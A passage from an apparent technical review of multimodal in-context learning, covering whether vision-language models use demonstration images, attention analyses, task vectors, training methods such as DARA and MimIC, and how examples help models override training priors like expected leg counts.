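- Matching shows two images, and the model has to give one made-up word if they belong to the same class and another if they don't.

The table gives each model's zero-shot accuracy, followed by its accuracy at whichever number of examples suited it best.

| Task | OpenFlamingo 9B | LLaVA-OneVision 72B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
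| Made-up names | 0 → 58.2% | 0 → 98.7% | 0 → 78.0% |
| Counting | 0 → 18.8% | 0.5 → 42.3% | 6.0 → 42.0% |
| Unknown operator | 5.0 → 7.8% | 33.3 → 75.6% | 24.0 → 92.0% |
| Unknown operator, two images | 0 → 8.9% | 38.3 → 47.8% | 36.0 → 74.0% |
| Boxed text | 0 → 0% | 48.5 → 51.7% | 39.3 → 50.0% |
| Matching | 0 → 29.1% | 0 → 70.3% | 0 → 58.2% |

The low starting points are unsurprising, since a model can't give a made-up name it has never seen. For counting and boxed text, Zong and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do the task without examples if the instruction were detailed enough. On those tasks the examples supply information the instruction left out, so a gain from adding them doesn't show much about whether the model used their images.

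Tests with made-up names are much better evidence, because a model that ignored the example images would be right at most about half the time. LLaVA-OneVision scored 98.7%, so it must have used those images. OpenFlamingo scored 58.2% and the nine-billion-parameter IDEFICS scored 59.2%, about the same as Frozen in 2021. Most of the evidence from deleting images came from tests of OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, which could barely use example images even when the task depended on them. The strongest sceptical claim, that models don't learn from the images in demonstrations, is therefore wrong for at least some later models.

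Model size seems to strongly affect whether more examples help. Zong and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA-OneVision that were trained on the same data but had language models of 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Only the largest improved on every task with more examples. The smaller versions did worse than guessing on matching and the two-image operator task as examples were added. Some of the larger models also got worse after the first few examples, and a technique that lets models handle longer prompts often made little difference.

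When Zong and colleagues replaced the images in the counting and operator tasks with written descriptions, accuracy rose faster and more consistently with each added example. The descriptions removed the perceptual difficulty but also made the prompts far shorter, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Wang and Li later compared text and images using an odd-one-out task.

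### Attention to the examples

Dos Santos and colleagues measured how much attention several models gave to each part of a captioning prompt. They began by blacking out the example images. Most of the seven models scored about the same as before, and both versions of InstructBLIP did better on two of the three benchmarks. The LLaVA models did better when the example images were removed altogether. The images were less useful than they might have been because the researchers had chosen examples whose images resembled the new one, so the captions alone already described similar scenes.

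The Idefics2 and LLaVA models attended mostly to the opening words of the prompt and to its end, which held the new image, the instruction and whatever the model had written so far, and less to the examples in between. LLaVA-Next-Interleave attended very little to the example images and rather more to their captions. Blacking out the images did not substantially change how attention was distributed.

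The attention maps also suggest why Idefics2 got worse at using demonstrations after instruction tuning. Before tuning, its middle and final layers spread attention across the example captions. Afterwards, almost nothing in the middle of the prompt received much attention beyond the first layer. Tuning may have taught the model to rely mainly on the instruction, which usually works but doesn't help when the examples define the task.

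Still, a model can attend to an image without making good use of it. One version of InstructBLIP concentrated its attention on the images and largely ignored the captions, and the captions it wrote got worse as examples were added. All of these models have nine billion parameters or fewer, so the findings may not apply to models the size of the largest LLaVA-OneVision.

### Where the images matter, and where examples override expectations

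Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, object that the sceptics had mostly tested captioning and general questions about photographs. They repeated the tests on other tasks with six open models of 4 to 80 billion parameters. Changing the example images again made little difference for images in unusual styles and for medical questions. For key information extraction, where the model must find a particular entry in an image full of text, removing or replacing the example images lowered accuracy, sometimes below the zero-shot level. Choosing examples with similar-looking images also helped most on this task, whereas choosing examples with similar text was generally better on the others.

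This supports their view that the importance of the images depends on the task, but the evidence is based on few correct answers. The 80-billion-parameter IDEFICS never got more than three of 200 key information extraction questions right. The researchers therefore used the newer IDEFICS2 to test altered examples, and it got 30 right with four intact examples.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether examples could override an expectation learned in training. They took yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether a picture contains two cats, and reversed every answer in the examples. They scored the model against the true answers, so accuracy well below 50% would mean it had adopted the reversed rule. No model did so with random examples or examples chosen for similar images, but all six open models fell well below 50% with examples chosen for similar text.

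Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that models can follow a rule that contradicts what they learned in training, but the models may only be copying answers. Examples with similar text ask nearly the same question, and if such questions tend to have the same true answer, copying an example's answer would also produce the reversed one. GPT-4o kept giving true answers whatever examples it received. The researchers suspect that its safety training led it to refuse to give false answers, but they could not check this. Researchers at Princeton later tested the influence of training priors with counterfactual images instead, such as one of a three-legged peacock.

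The other two tests involved behaviour that was probably rare in training. One consisted of 500 unanswerable questions, such as what colour some writing is when the picture contains no writing. Without examples, the 80-billion-parameter IDEFICS correctly declined to answer 2% of them. This rose to 59.6% with eight random examples and to as much as 75.8% with examples that had similar text. GPT-4o went from 28.2% to 33.4%, and to 46.6% with the best selection method. Half the pool of examples had real answers, so the prompts did not simply teach the models to refuse, but a model that declined every question would still have scored 100%.

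The final test was to count a letter in a word displayed as an image, such as the r's in "strawberry". Eight random examples raised GPT-4o's score from 77.4% to 91.4% and that of the 80-billion-parameter IDEFICS from 36.4% to 76.6%. These gains are large for a question that is clear without examples, although some of the open models' improvement may again have come from learning how to present the answer.

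### Getting models to use the example images

Three more recent projects try to increase what models get from demonstrations, and all of them involve some training.

*True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by several of the researchers behind the deleted-image tests, introduces DARA, a method that trains only about a hundred numbers. In the language model's first layer, DARA multiplies the attention scores for each image by a learned factor before the scores become attention weights. A factor above one generally strengthens that image's influence. Each attention head has its own factor for every image, so four example images, one new image and 32 heads require 160 factors. The model's original weights stay fixed.

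The researchers also created TrueMICL, a set of seven tasks that a model should be unable to solve without the example images. In one, the image shows a clock and the answer is the product of the two numbers its hands point to. Twenty people who tried the tasks generally failed without demonstrations and did better with them. The table shows average accuracy across the seven tasks, with four demonstrations in every column but the first. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains small additions to a model's weights.

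| Model | No demonstrations | Text of demonstrations only | Complete demonstrations | With LoRA | With DARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 36.4% | 41.0% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 83.0% |
| Idefics3 | 26.0% | 29.1% | 42.0% | 45.4% | 48.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 23.0% | 27.9% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 52.8% |

DARA adds between five and eight points to what complete demonstrations achieve. Restoring the example images, shown by the difference between the second and third columns, has a far larger effect and involves no training. It raised unmodified Qwen2-VL's score by almost 37 points, so that model was already making heavy use of the images. On VQAv2, the same model scored 78.6% with no demonstrations, 78.7% with only their text and 79.1% with the images as well. Qwen2-VL doesn't need example images to answer VQAv2 questions, so the small gain there doesn't show that it ignores them.

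DARA also lacks part of the appeal of in-context learning because it must be trained on 30 solved examples of a task. Factors trained on one task improved scores on others by up to 4.7 points, though usually by less than factors trained on those tasks directly.

Tanaka, Nishimura and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Visual Neglect*, argue that ignoring the images can be the right policy. They consider how much an image reveals about the answer once the text is known, a quantity written I(V;Y|T), for image V, answer Y and text T. Each bit of attention to an image also has a cost, because irrelevant detail can get in the way. Their formula for the best weight to give the images is

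α = max(0, 1 − λ / I(V;Y|T)),

where λ sets how much an image has to add before it is worth using. They set λ to 0.15. If an image adds 0.10, the formula gives it no weight, and if it adds 0.30, it gets a weight of 0.5.

This explanation fits the contrast between VQAv2 and TrueMICL well, but it is plausible, not proven, because the derivation assumes a simplified linear form of attention and the paper defines information gain differently at the start than in its main theorem.

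The accompanying method trains a small network to estimate the gain, then uses the estimates to rescale attention and pick demonstrations. On TrueMICL it reached 63.6%, compared with 58.9% for DARA and 52.1% for ordinary demonstrations. On four other benchmarks, it beat the best competing method by 1.5 to 3.9 points. The experiments used only LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL-Chat, both old models by 2026. They also used eight demonstrations with LLaVA-1.5, the number at which dos Santos and colleagues saw the captions of its smaller version collapse, so it would be good to repeat the experiments on models designed for several images.

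*ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model itself to find its own demonstrations. The model can search a collection of solved examples by image or by description, open the promising ones, add them to its prompt or remove them, and stop when it has enough. For a question about growth in a bar chart, it might first find examples of reading values from charts, then search for questions about percentage increases. The model is first fine-tuned on its own successful searches, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and penalizes long searches and long prompts.

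Across seven benchmarks and three Qwen models, ActICL scored on average 11.6 points higher than the usual similarity search and 4.4 points higher than the best earlier method. The 11.6-point gain reflects improvements in both the model's choice of examples and its answers, since the training affects both. When Li and colleagues held the examples fixed, their model still beat one fine-tuned for the same tasks with LoRA by 2.2 points.

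To test the choice of examples separately, the researchers gave the trained model's selections to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol without changing its weights. With four examples per question, its average score on three benchmarks was 3.5 points higher than with examples chosen by similarity. Better examples evidently help even a strong model, but this comparison doesn't show whether the benefit came from their images or their text.

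## The odd-one-out experiment and where image examples fail

Image examples often help a model less than text examples do. Removing images from a prompt can show that the model needs them, but it doesn't explain this gap. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) looked for the reason by giving four models the same puzzle in words and in pictures.

The puzzles use a format adapted from TrueMICL. Each contains a group of coloured shapes, and the model has to name the odd one out. There are four possible shapes and ten possible colours. In one puzzle, grey is the rare colour and star is the rare shape, so the correct answer depends on the demonstrations. All four demonstrations in this prompt have a colour as the answer, so the correct answer is "grey", but the model answered "star". In the text version, sentences describe the shapes and colours, so the model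 doesn't have to recognise them in an image.

| Model | Text, no demonstrations | Text, four demonstrations | Images, no demonstrations | Images, four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.8% | 88.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 50.0% | 80.5% | 43.6% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 49.4% | 91.4% | 44.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 50.0% | 89.7% | 48.0% | 78.8% |

Without demonstrations, even a model with perfect vision would get only about half the puzzles right, because it would have to guess whether colour or shape counted. The zero-shot scores with images are close to that limit, so the models could usually find at least one odd feature in a picture. But they may have favoured whichever feature was easier to see, so poor perception could still explain some of the errors they made when given demonstrations.

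Four demonstrations helped every model in both formats, but all four models then scored higher in text than with images. The gap was smaller for the larger models, falling from 24.8 points to 4.3 for Qwen and from 18.5 to 10.9 for Gemma. Qwen's gap narrowed partly because the larger model scored eight points lower in text, but it also scored 12.5 points higher with images. In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang and colleagues also found that larger models did better. Average accuracy on six VL-ICL Bench tasks rose by 2.3 points from the 3B to the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, and by 10.5 points from the 9B to the 80B version of IDEFICS.

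Wang and Li sorted the errors by whether the model had named the right type of feature. If it answered "star" when the examples called for a colour, it had not applied the right rule. Answering "triangle" when the odd shape was a square was a different error, because the model correctly named a shape but chose the wrong one. Both types of error were more common with images. The second type could be an ordinary mistake in perception.

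### Forming the rule and applying it

To explain the gap, Wang and Li divide in-context learning into two stages. The model must first form a task mapping from the demonstrations (here, perhaps, "name the rare colour") and then transfer it to the new question. They looked for each stage in the model's attention.

For the first stage, Wang and Li measured the attention from the answer in each demonstration to different parts of its image. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on the correct odd item, and little went to the item that was odd in the other respect. This happened whether or not the model solved the new puzzle, so they conclude that a model can form the mapping even when it answers incorrectly.

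For the second stage, Wang and Li measured attention from the last token of the new question, where the model produces its answer. In the middle layers, this token barely attended to the demonstrations' answers or the relevant items. Its attention to them rose sharply only in the late layers, after the demonstrations' own attention to the correct items had faded. Wang and Li conclude that the model forms the mapping but does not reliably transfer it. They found the same sequence in 50 questions about more realistic images, for which they marked the relevant regions by hand.

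The attention patterns don't establish this explanation. The answer in a demonstration is a word such as "grey", and its attention to a grey object may only reflect a match between the word and the thing it names. The model could make that match without inferring that the task is to name the rare colour.

Late attention is also not necessarily too late, because a token's vector carries information forward from one layer to the next. The word "grey" may therefore retain what it gathered in the middle layers after its attention has moved elsewhere. The small transformers that Huang and colleagues studied also gathered information at the labels first and retrieved it in a later layer. Wang and Li do not report the same measurements for the text puzzles. If the last token also attended to text demonstrations late, the delay could not explain why images did worse.

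### What happened when they changed the attention

Wang and Li also made attention uniform across the image tokens, so that the models could no longer attend to some items more than others. With four demonstrations, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 45.4% for the smaller Qwen model, from 78.5% to 52.2% for the larger one, and from 72.9% to 50.6% for the smaller Gemma model. These scores are close to the zero-shot level, as one would expect if the models had lost the benefit of the demonstrations.

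The larger Gemma model's accuracy, however, fell from 78.6% to 0.0%. Even random guesses would sometimes be right, so a score of zero suggests that the intervention broke the model more generally. Wang and Li don't say they limited the change to the demonstrations or to the middle layers. If the change also affected the new puzzle's image, accuracy would fall even if the model had understood the examples well.

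A control would help separate these possibilities. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), a study of how models find information in long prompts, disabled 58 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that seemed to retrieve this information. For comparison, it disabled 58 random heads, and then random heads from the same layers as the original 58. Wang and Li report no similar control, such as flattening attention only to irrelevant regions.

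Their baseline scores also need careful interpretation. The smaller Qwen model scored 63.60% with four image demonstrations in the main comparison but 69.09% before the intervention, probably because the first score comes from 1,000 questions and the second from a separate test set of 290. The zero-shot scores in the intervention table match those in the main comparison, so that table seems to combine results from different questions.

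The proposed fix, Mapping-Guided Inference, is meant to strengthen the second stage without training. It finds the layer where the demonstrations' answers attend most narrowly to their images and records which image tokens they attend to. In later layers, it increases the new question's attention to those tokens. The main formula adds the earlier attention pattern to the later one, but this worked poorly, so the version Wang and Li tested instead multiplies the attention to the selected tokens, usually by two.

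The fix raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 69.09% to 70.17%, or about three more correct answers out of 290. It made no difference to the larger Qwen model on this task. Across all four models and four tasks, no gain was larger than 1.2 points. In the tests used to choose the fix's settings, the smaller Qwen model never scored above 68.97%, slightly below its baseline in the main results. Finding the right layer also added about 0.9 seconds to each question, roughly doubling the time. Gains this small are weak evidence that transfer is the main bottleneck, though changing attention may just be a poor way to improve transfer.

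### A different location for the failure

*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) found evidence that points to an earlier stage. Without examples, Qwen2-VL-2B sorted small photographs into four categories with 94% accuracy. Adding one correctly labelled example reduced its accuracy to 43%, and 83% of its answers repeated that example's label. The answers were still valid category names, so the problem was not their format.

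Rostami then replaced the category names with arbitrary words such as "alpha", which forced the models to learn the labels from the examples. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the largest gap in the odd-one-out experiment, went from 48% to 100% at naming simple shapes this way. It can therefore learn a simple link between images and words from examples. The odd-one-out puzzle also requires comparing several items and working out which feature matters, which may be what makes it difficult.

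Qwen2-VL-2B barely learned the arbitrary names, reaching 39% with 16 examples. To find out where it failed, Rostami trained small LoRA additions in one part of the model at a time. Training the connecting network raised accuracy to 91%, the early layers of the language model to 96%, and the middle layers to 63%. Training the late layers lowered accuracy to 8%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

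If the main problem were that late layers failed to apply a mapping the model had already formed, training those layers should have helped. Rostami concludes that the model fails to combine the images and text of the demonstrations properly in the first place. But changes to early layers affect every later layer, so fixing the problem by training early layers does not prove that it started there. Rostami also describes rewarding the true category name when the examples used arbitrary words, which is puzzling because it would seem to teach the model to ignore the examples. It would be good to see the result repeated, especially on the models Wang and Li used.

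### Storing a task in a vector

Another way to study task mappings is to extract one from the model and insert it elsewhere. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested this on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They gave a model five text examples, such as "Greece : Athens", and copied a middle layer's vector at the colon before the next answer. They then gave the model an image representing a different country, with no instruction or examples, and inserted the copied vector at the corresponding position. The model often responded with that country's capital.

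A vector used in this way is called a task vector. Across six tasks, inserting one raised Idefics2's accuracy from 1% with the image alone to 51%. Putting the text examples in the prompt instead gave only 18%, because the model tended to describe the image or repeat the input. The text examples must have produced a usable vector here too, but the model did not apply it to the image. This result is better evidence of a transfer failure than Wang and Li's attention maps, because inserting the vector changed the answers. However, it concerns transfer from text examples to an image, not from one image to another.

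Examples with images gave 43% in the prompt but only 31% when Luo and colleagues converted them into a task vector. They also translated the vectors into words that the model associated with them. For a task about the flavour of food, text examples produced words such as "flavor" and "taste", while image examples produced "yes", "none" and "anger". The images therefore seem to convey the task less clearly, which suggests a problem in forming the mapping as well as in transferring it.

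With both kinds of example, the task usually became recognisable about halfway through the layers and the answer emerged in the last tenth. This is another reason to doubt that using the demonstrations late is itself a fault. Vectors from the text-only language model behind Idefics2 worked as well as Idefics2's own, at 52%, so the multimodal model seems to have inherited much of this ability.

Task vectors can also replace long prompts. Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, used the following procedure:

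1. Run the model on 100 prompts, each with four different demonstrations, and average the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Use another 100 labelled examples to find a set of heads where inserting these averages improves the answers.
3. For each new question, replace the output of those heads with the stored averages.

The model never has to fit all 400 demonstrations into one prompt, and its weights stay fixed. On VizWiz, the photographs and questions from blind people, Idefics2 scored 31.3% with no demonstrations, 43.8% with eight ordinary demonstrations, and 52.5% with the stored averages. On OK-VQA, its score rose only from 52.4% to 53.0%. Much of the VizWiz gain may again have come from learning when to respond "Unanswerable".

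Fine-tuning Qwen-VL on the same number of VizWiz examples gave it a VizWiz score of 62.0%, compared with 45.6% for the stored averages, but reduced its OK-VQA score from 58.6% to 25.1%. A stored task vector avoids this damage because the user can stop inserting it.

The choice of heads matters. Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Where and What Matters*, found that the heads most affected by demonstrations were consistent within a task but differed between tasks and models. They selected those heads directly and chose among several stored values for each, instead of using one average. This raised Qwen-VL's VizWiz score from 45.6% to 58.3% and cut the time needed to find the heads from 100 minutes to 88 seconds.

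*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) cites a proof that adding fixed task vectors can express only a very simple class of rules. Naming a capital may need little more than a signal to retrieve a known fact, but the odd-one-out puzzle requires a comparison that depends on the new image.

### Training a model to imitate demonstrations

MimIC, from Jiang, Fu and colleagues, in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, adjusts the effect of the demonstrations to suit each question. It starts from a property of attention. When a token in the new question attends to the whole prompt, the output of an attention head is

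(1 − μ) × A(question) + μ × A(demonstrations),

where each A is the result of attending to that part alone and μ is the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations. The same expression can be written as

A(question) + μ × [A(demonstrations) − A(question)].

The second term is the shift that the demonstrations cause. MimIC replaces the part in square brackets with a trained vector for each head and estimates μ from the token being processed. The direction of the shift is therefore fixed after training, but its size can vary. If a question needs little help from the demonstrations, μ can be close to zero.

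To train these additions, Jiang and colleagues ran the original model with demonstrations and the modified model without them. They adjusted the additions so that the two models' internal vectors became more alike and the modified model gave correct answers. The original weights stayed fixed. The additions contained about 260,000 numbers, compared with 25 million for LoRA on the older of the two models tested.

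| Idefics 9B | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO (caption score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 29.3 | 30.5 | 63.1 |
| 32 demonstrations | 56.2 | 48.5 | 105.9 |
| LoRA | 55.6 | 47.1 | 97.8 |
| MimIC | 59.6 | 52.1 | 114.9 |

MimIC did better than the demonstrations it was meant to imitate, but it also learned from the correct answers to 1,000 examples. Some of the improvement probably came from this ordinary training on the task, because the imitation was only partial. On VQAv2, MimIC reduced the average distance between the model's internal vectors and those produced by 32 demonstrations from 43.0 to 30.2. The image-removal studies also found that this model gained little from the example images on VQAv2, so a good imitation need not contain much visual information.

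Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, trained an even smaller addition, just two vectors with about 8,000 numbers in total. They added one vector to the prompt tokens that introduce the answer and the other to most of the remaining tokens, including those from the image, before the first layer of the language model. With LLaVA-Interleave-7B, this raised the VQAv2 score from 27.7% to 76.1%, slightly above MimIC's 75.2%.

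Ding and colleagues conclude that the vectors "mainly elicit answers the model already holds". The vision encoder was unchanged, and eight ordinary demonstrations had already raised the score to 68.6%, so most of the improvement did not require training.

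## The three-legged peacock and examples that make a model trust the image

Kun Wang, Xindi Wu and colleagues at Princeton University showed a model a picture of a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs it had. The model answered "2". When they put pictures of other animals before the question, each labeled with the correct number of legs, the model answered "3". In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, they tested how often examples have this effect, and why.

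A training prior is an expectation that a model learned in training, such as that birds have two legs. It usually helps, since nearly every bird in a photograph has two legs. It causes errors when the picture shows something else and the model still gives the expected answer.

### How often models give the expected answer

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the leg-counting task. The researchers used an image generator to add one leg to 23 birds and 68 mammals. Five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images. They counted the altered animals' legs correctly only 2% of the time, and 94% of their answers gave the usual number.

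Vo and colleagues then checked whether the vision encoder captured the extra leg. They trained a simple classifier on the vectors from the encoder of a small LLaVA-OneVision model, and it told four-legged mammals from five-legged ones with 95% accuracy. The complete model scored 50%, the same as guessing, because it answered "4" almost every time. This suggests that the language model received the evidence but didn't use it. However, the five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of editing, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of that instead. The small model also scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, so it was poor at counting even when its training gave it no reason to expect a particular number.

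Newer models do better but make the same kind of mistake. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 554 pairs of pictures that differ in a single count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. People scored 98.9% on the usual pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, while the models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number, far more than ordinary miscounting would produce.

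Recognising the animal seems to be enough to trigger the error. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results hardly changed. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. So did a written warning that some images were altered and that the model should count only what it could see.

Examples might work better than a warning, but the first attempt had mixed results. Vo and colleagues put one four-legged and one five-legged animal in the prompt. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, while o4-mini's stayed below 2%, and its reasoning sometimes contradicted the labels. Adding a hint that the new animal had an unusual number of legs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 60.8%. However, every altered animal had exactly one extra leg, so a model could use the hint to answer "5" for a dog without counting.

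### Five tasks and the shortcuts they rule out

The Princeton researchers designed their test to make such shortcuts harder. It has five tasks:

| Task | Possible answers | Usual image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 1 to 5 | A peacock with two legs | A peacock with three |
| Colour of an animal | Six colours | A black raven | A pink raven |
| Shape of a traffic sign | Six shapes | An octagonal stop sign | A diamond-shaped one |
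| Direction an object faces | Front, back, left, right, up, down | An object facing left | An object facing up |
| Position of one object relative to another | Left, right, front, behind, top, bottom | A common arrangement | An unlikely one |

The set contains 650 usual images and 510 altered ones. The study calls the usual images "real", but Google's Gemini generated or redrew all of them to keep a model from reacting to the difference between a photograph and a generated picture. Two people independently answered the question for each image without knowing the intended answer, and an image stayed in the set only if both gave that answer and found no fault with the picture. Of the 936 altered candidates, 426 failed this check.

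Each possible answer appears equally often in the demonstrations, as far as the number of examples allows, so a model gains nothing by picking the most common label. In the earlier voting test, that strategy alone matched IDEFICS on classification. Where possible, half the examples show usual images and half show altered ones, so the model can't succeed by learning to avoid the usual answer.

Comparing the two types of image tests whether the examples only taught the model how to word its answers, in which case accuracy should rise about equally on both. The researchers also asked the same questions about plain coloured shapes, to check that the models could do the tasks when no training prior was involved.

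Even with balanced answers, the counting task has a weakness. The usual animals have two or four legs, so every example with one, three or five legs shows an altered animal. A model could learn from the prompt that odd numbers are common and guess them more often without relying more on the image. The direction task has a similar problem, because "up" and "down" are correct only for altered images. The Princeton researchers acknowledge that this task tests rare orientations in general and can't isolate expectations about a particular object. The colour and shape tasks have neither weakness.

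### What 16 examples changed

With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 on usual ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on usual ones, although it started at about 87% on usual images and had room to improve. The difference between altered and usual images is hard to explain as learning the answer format.

The gains came with losses on usual images. Leg counting fell by 6.3 points for the 235B model and 7.0 for the 32B model, which also lost 3.8 points on colour. The exact size of the drop in counting is uncertain, because the 32B model's reported changes of +32.6 on altered animals and −7.0 on usual ones would average about +15, but the reported overall change in counting is +20.7.

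A large gain can also leave a model with a low score. Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 4.2% to 35.8% on altered animals, when guessing among five numbers would give about 20%. Gemma-4 31B, a Google model, rose from 21.3% to 70.1%, which is much better evidence of counting. Overall counting accuracy also depended a good deal on the choice of examples, with a standard deviation of about 15 points across ten different sets of 16 for both models.

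The study reports that all five model families improved, by 9.7 to 30.3 points across usual and altered images together. These are the reported scores, with a last column that averages the gains the study lists for the separate tasks, weighted by their number of images:

| Model | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | Reported gain | Average of the task gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% | 9.7 | 10.0 |
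| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% | 30.3 | 19.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% | 11.5 | 11.1 |

The last two columns should be nearly the same, but for three models they are far apart. Qwen2.5-VL gained no more than 4.4 points on any single task, so it can't have gained 15.5 overall. Most of the difference is in the zero-shot scores. The results for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 are much more consistent, and the evidence for the other families is weaker than the headline range suggests.

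Part of Qwen3.5's large gain also has a simpler explanation, which is that the model had probably misunderstood the question until it saw examples. Without examples, it scored 15% at naming the direction of a plain arrow-like shape, slightly below guessing, and with 16 examples it scored 99.9%. Expectations about arrows can't explain that result.

Small models gained little or got worse. The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL improved less than the larger ones, and their gains were not concentrated on altered images. The 8B version lost 11.5 points at judging direction in altered images. Qwen3.5 4B fell from 95% without examples to 23% with them at counting plain circles. The Princeton researchers suggest that very long prompts may be the cause, since 16 or 32 examples can exceed 100,000 tokens. But each image takes up only 256 tokens in Qwen3-VL, so 33 images would take up about 8,400. The drop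 looks more like the collapse that Rostami found in another small model after a single example.

### Whether the content of the examples matters

Earlier studies had claimed that models mostly ignore the images in demonstrations. The Princeton researchers checked this by changing the 16 examples they gave Qwen3-VL 32B before a leg-counting question:

| Examples in the prompt | Leg-counting accuracy |
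|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals, with leg counts | 54.4% |
| The same, with blank images | 28.4% |
| Plain shapes, with counts | 43.5% |
| Animals, with colours | 34.6% |
| Traffic signs, with shapes | 25.2% |

When the example images were blank, the model did worse than with no examples, so neither the longer prompt nor the list of answers explains the gain. Examples with plain shapes gave about half the benefit, even though they contain nothing about animals with odd numbers of legs. That fits the idea that examples of counting get the model to count.

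Shuffling the labels, so that answers no longer matched their images, affected large and small models differently. In the tasks with plain shapes, 32 mislabelled examples lowered Qwen3-VL 235B's score from 81.1% to 57.5%. The 2B version's score barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%, so it can hardly have been using the labels.

Examples also helped when the prompt included a misleading sentence. Adding a statement such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" just before the question lowered counting accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9% without examples, and from 53.7% to 51.0% with 16 examples.

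### Examples as evidence about which route to take

The Princeton researchers explain these results as the model selecting between methods it already has. It can answer a question about legs in at least two ways. It can recognise the animal and recall how many legs such animals have, or it can find the legs in the picture and count them. On this account, the examples make it more likely to count.

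The idea goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Bayesian inference means starting with a degree of belief in each possible explanation and adjusting it as evidence comes in. Xie and colleagues argue that training on ordinary text teaches a model to do something similar. A short biography typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that infers early that the text is a biography will predict the rest better. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden pattern a concept. Given a prompt like "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", the model infers the concept the examples share and continues with "Polish".

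They proved that, for a simplified type of text, predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows. The proof requires that the concept the examples share be in the training data, and that each example reveal enough about it to outweigh the unnatural jumps between examples. They then trained small networks on artificial text built from five concepts. More examples and longer ones both improved accuracy. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept or when the examples came from concepts not in the training data.

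The Princeton version replaces concepts with routes to an answer:

p(A | I, Q, D) = Σₛ p(A | I, Q, s) × p(s | I, Q, D)

Here I is the new image, Q the question, D the set of demonstrations, A a possible answer, and s a route, meaning a particular combination of the model's abilities. The term p(s | I, Q, D) is the weight the model gives route s after processing the whole prompt, and p(A | I, Q, s) is the probability that route s leads to answer A. Σₛ adds up the products of these two terms over all routes.

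As an invented example, suppose the model has only two routes to an answer about the peacock, recalling the usual number or using the image, and starts with odds of 4:1 in favour of recall. It then sees four demonstrations of altered animals, and each correct label is twice as likely if the answers come from the image as if they come from the usual number. Each demonstration therefore halves the odds, to 2:1, 1:1, 1:2 and finally 1:4. The weight on the image-based route rises from 20% to 80%.

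Suppose the image-based route gives "3" for this peacock 90% of the time and the other route does so 5% of the time. The probability of the correct answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%, before the demonstrations and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%, after them.

The same arithmetic predicts that the demonstrations lower accuracy on ordinary two-legged peacocks, for which the usual number is always right. If counting is right 90% of the time, the shift in weight lowers accuracy from 98% to 92%. The demonstrations should also help little when the model counts badly. If the image-based route finds the third leg only 30% of the time, the same four demonstrations raise the probability of "3" only to 25%. A demonstration with an ordinary animal should have little effect whether the model counts well or badly, because both routes predict the same label.

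The formula describes the results, but the study never measures the weights. There is also evidence that language models do not follow Bayesian rules strictly. *AutoElicit* (2024) summarises an argument about the martingale property from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024). If a Bayesian learner draws a new example from its own predictions and adds it to the evidence, its predictions should stay the same on average, and language models violate this. This doesn't rule out the selection account, since examples could shift a model from one route to another without following Bayes' rule exactly. But the exact halving in the invented example shouldn't be taken as a description of what happens inside Qwen3-VL.

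### Blocking the peacock

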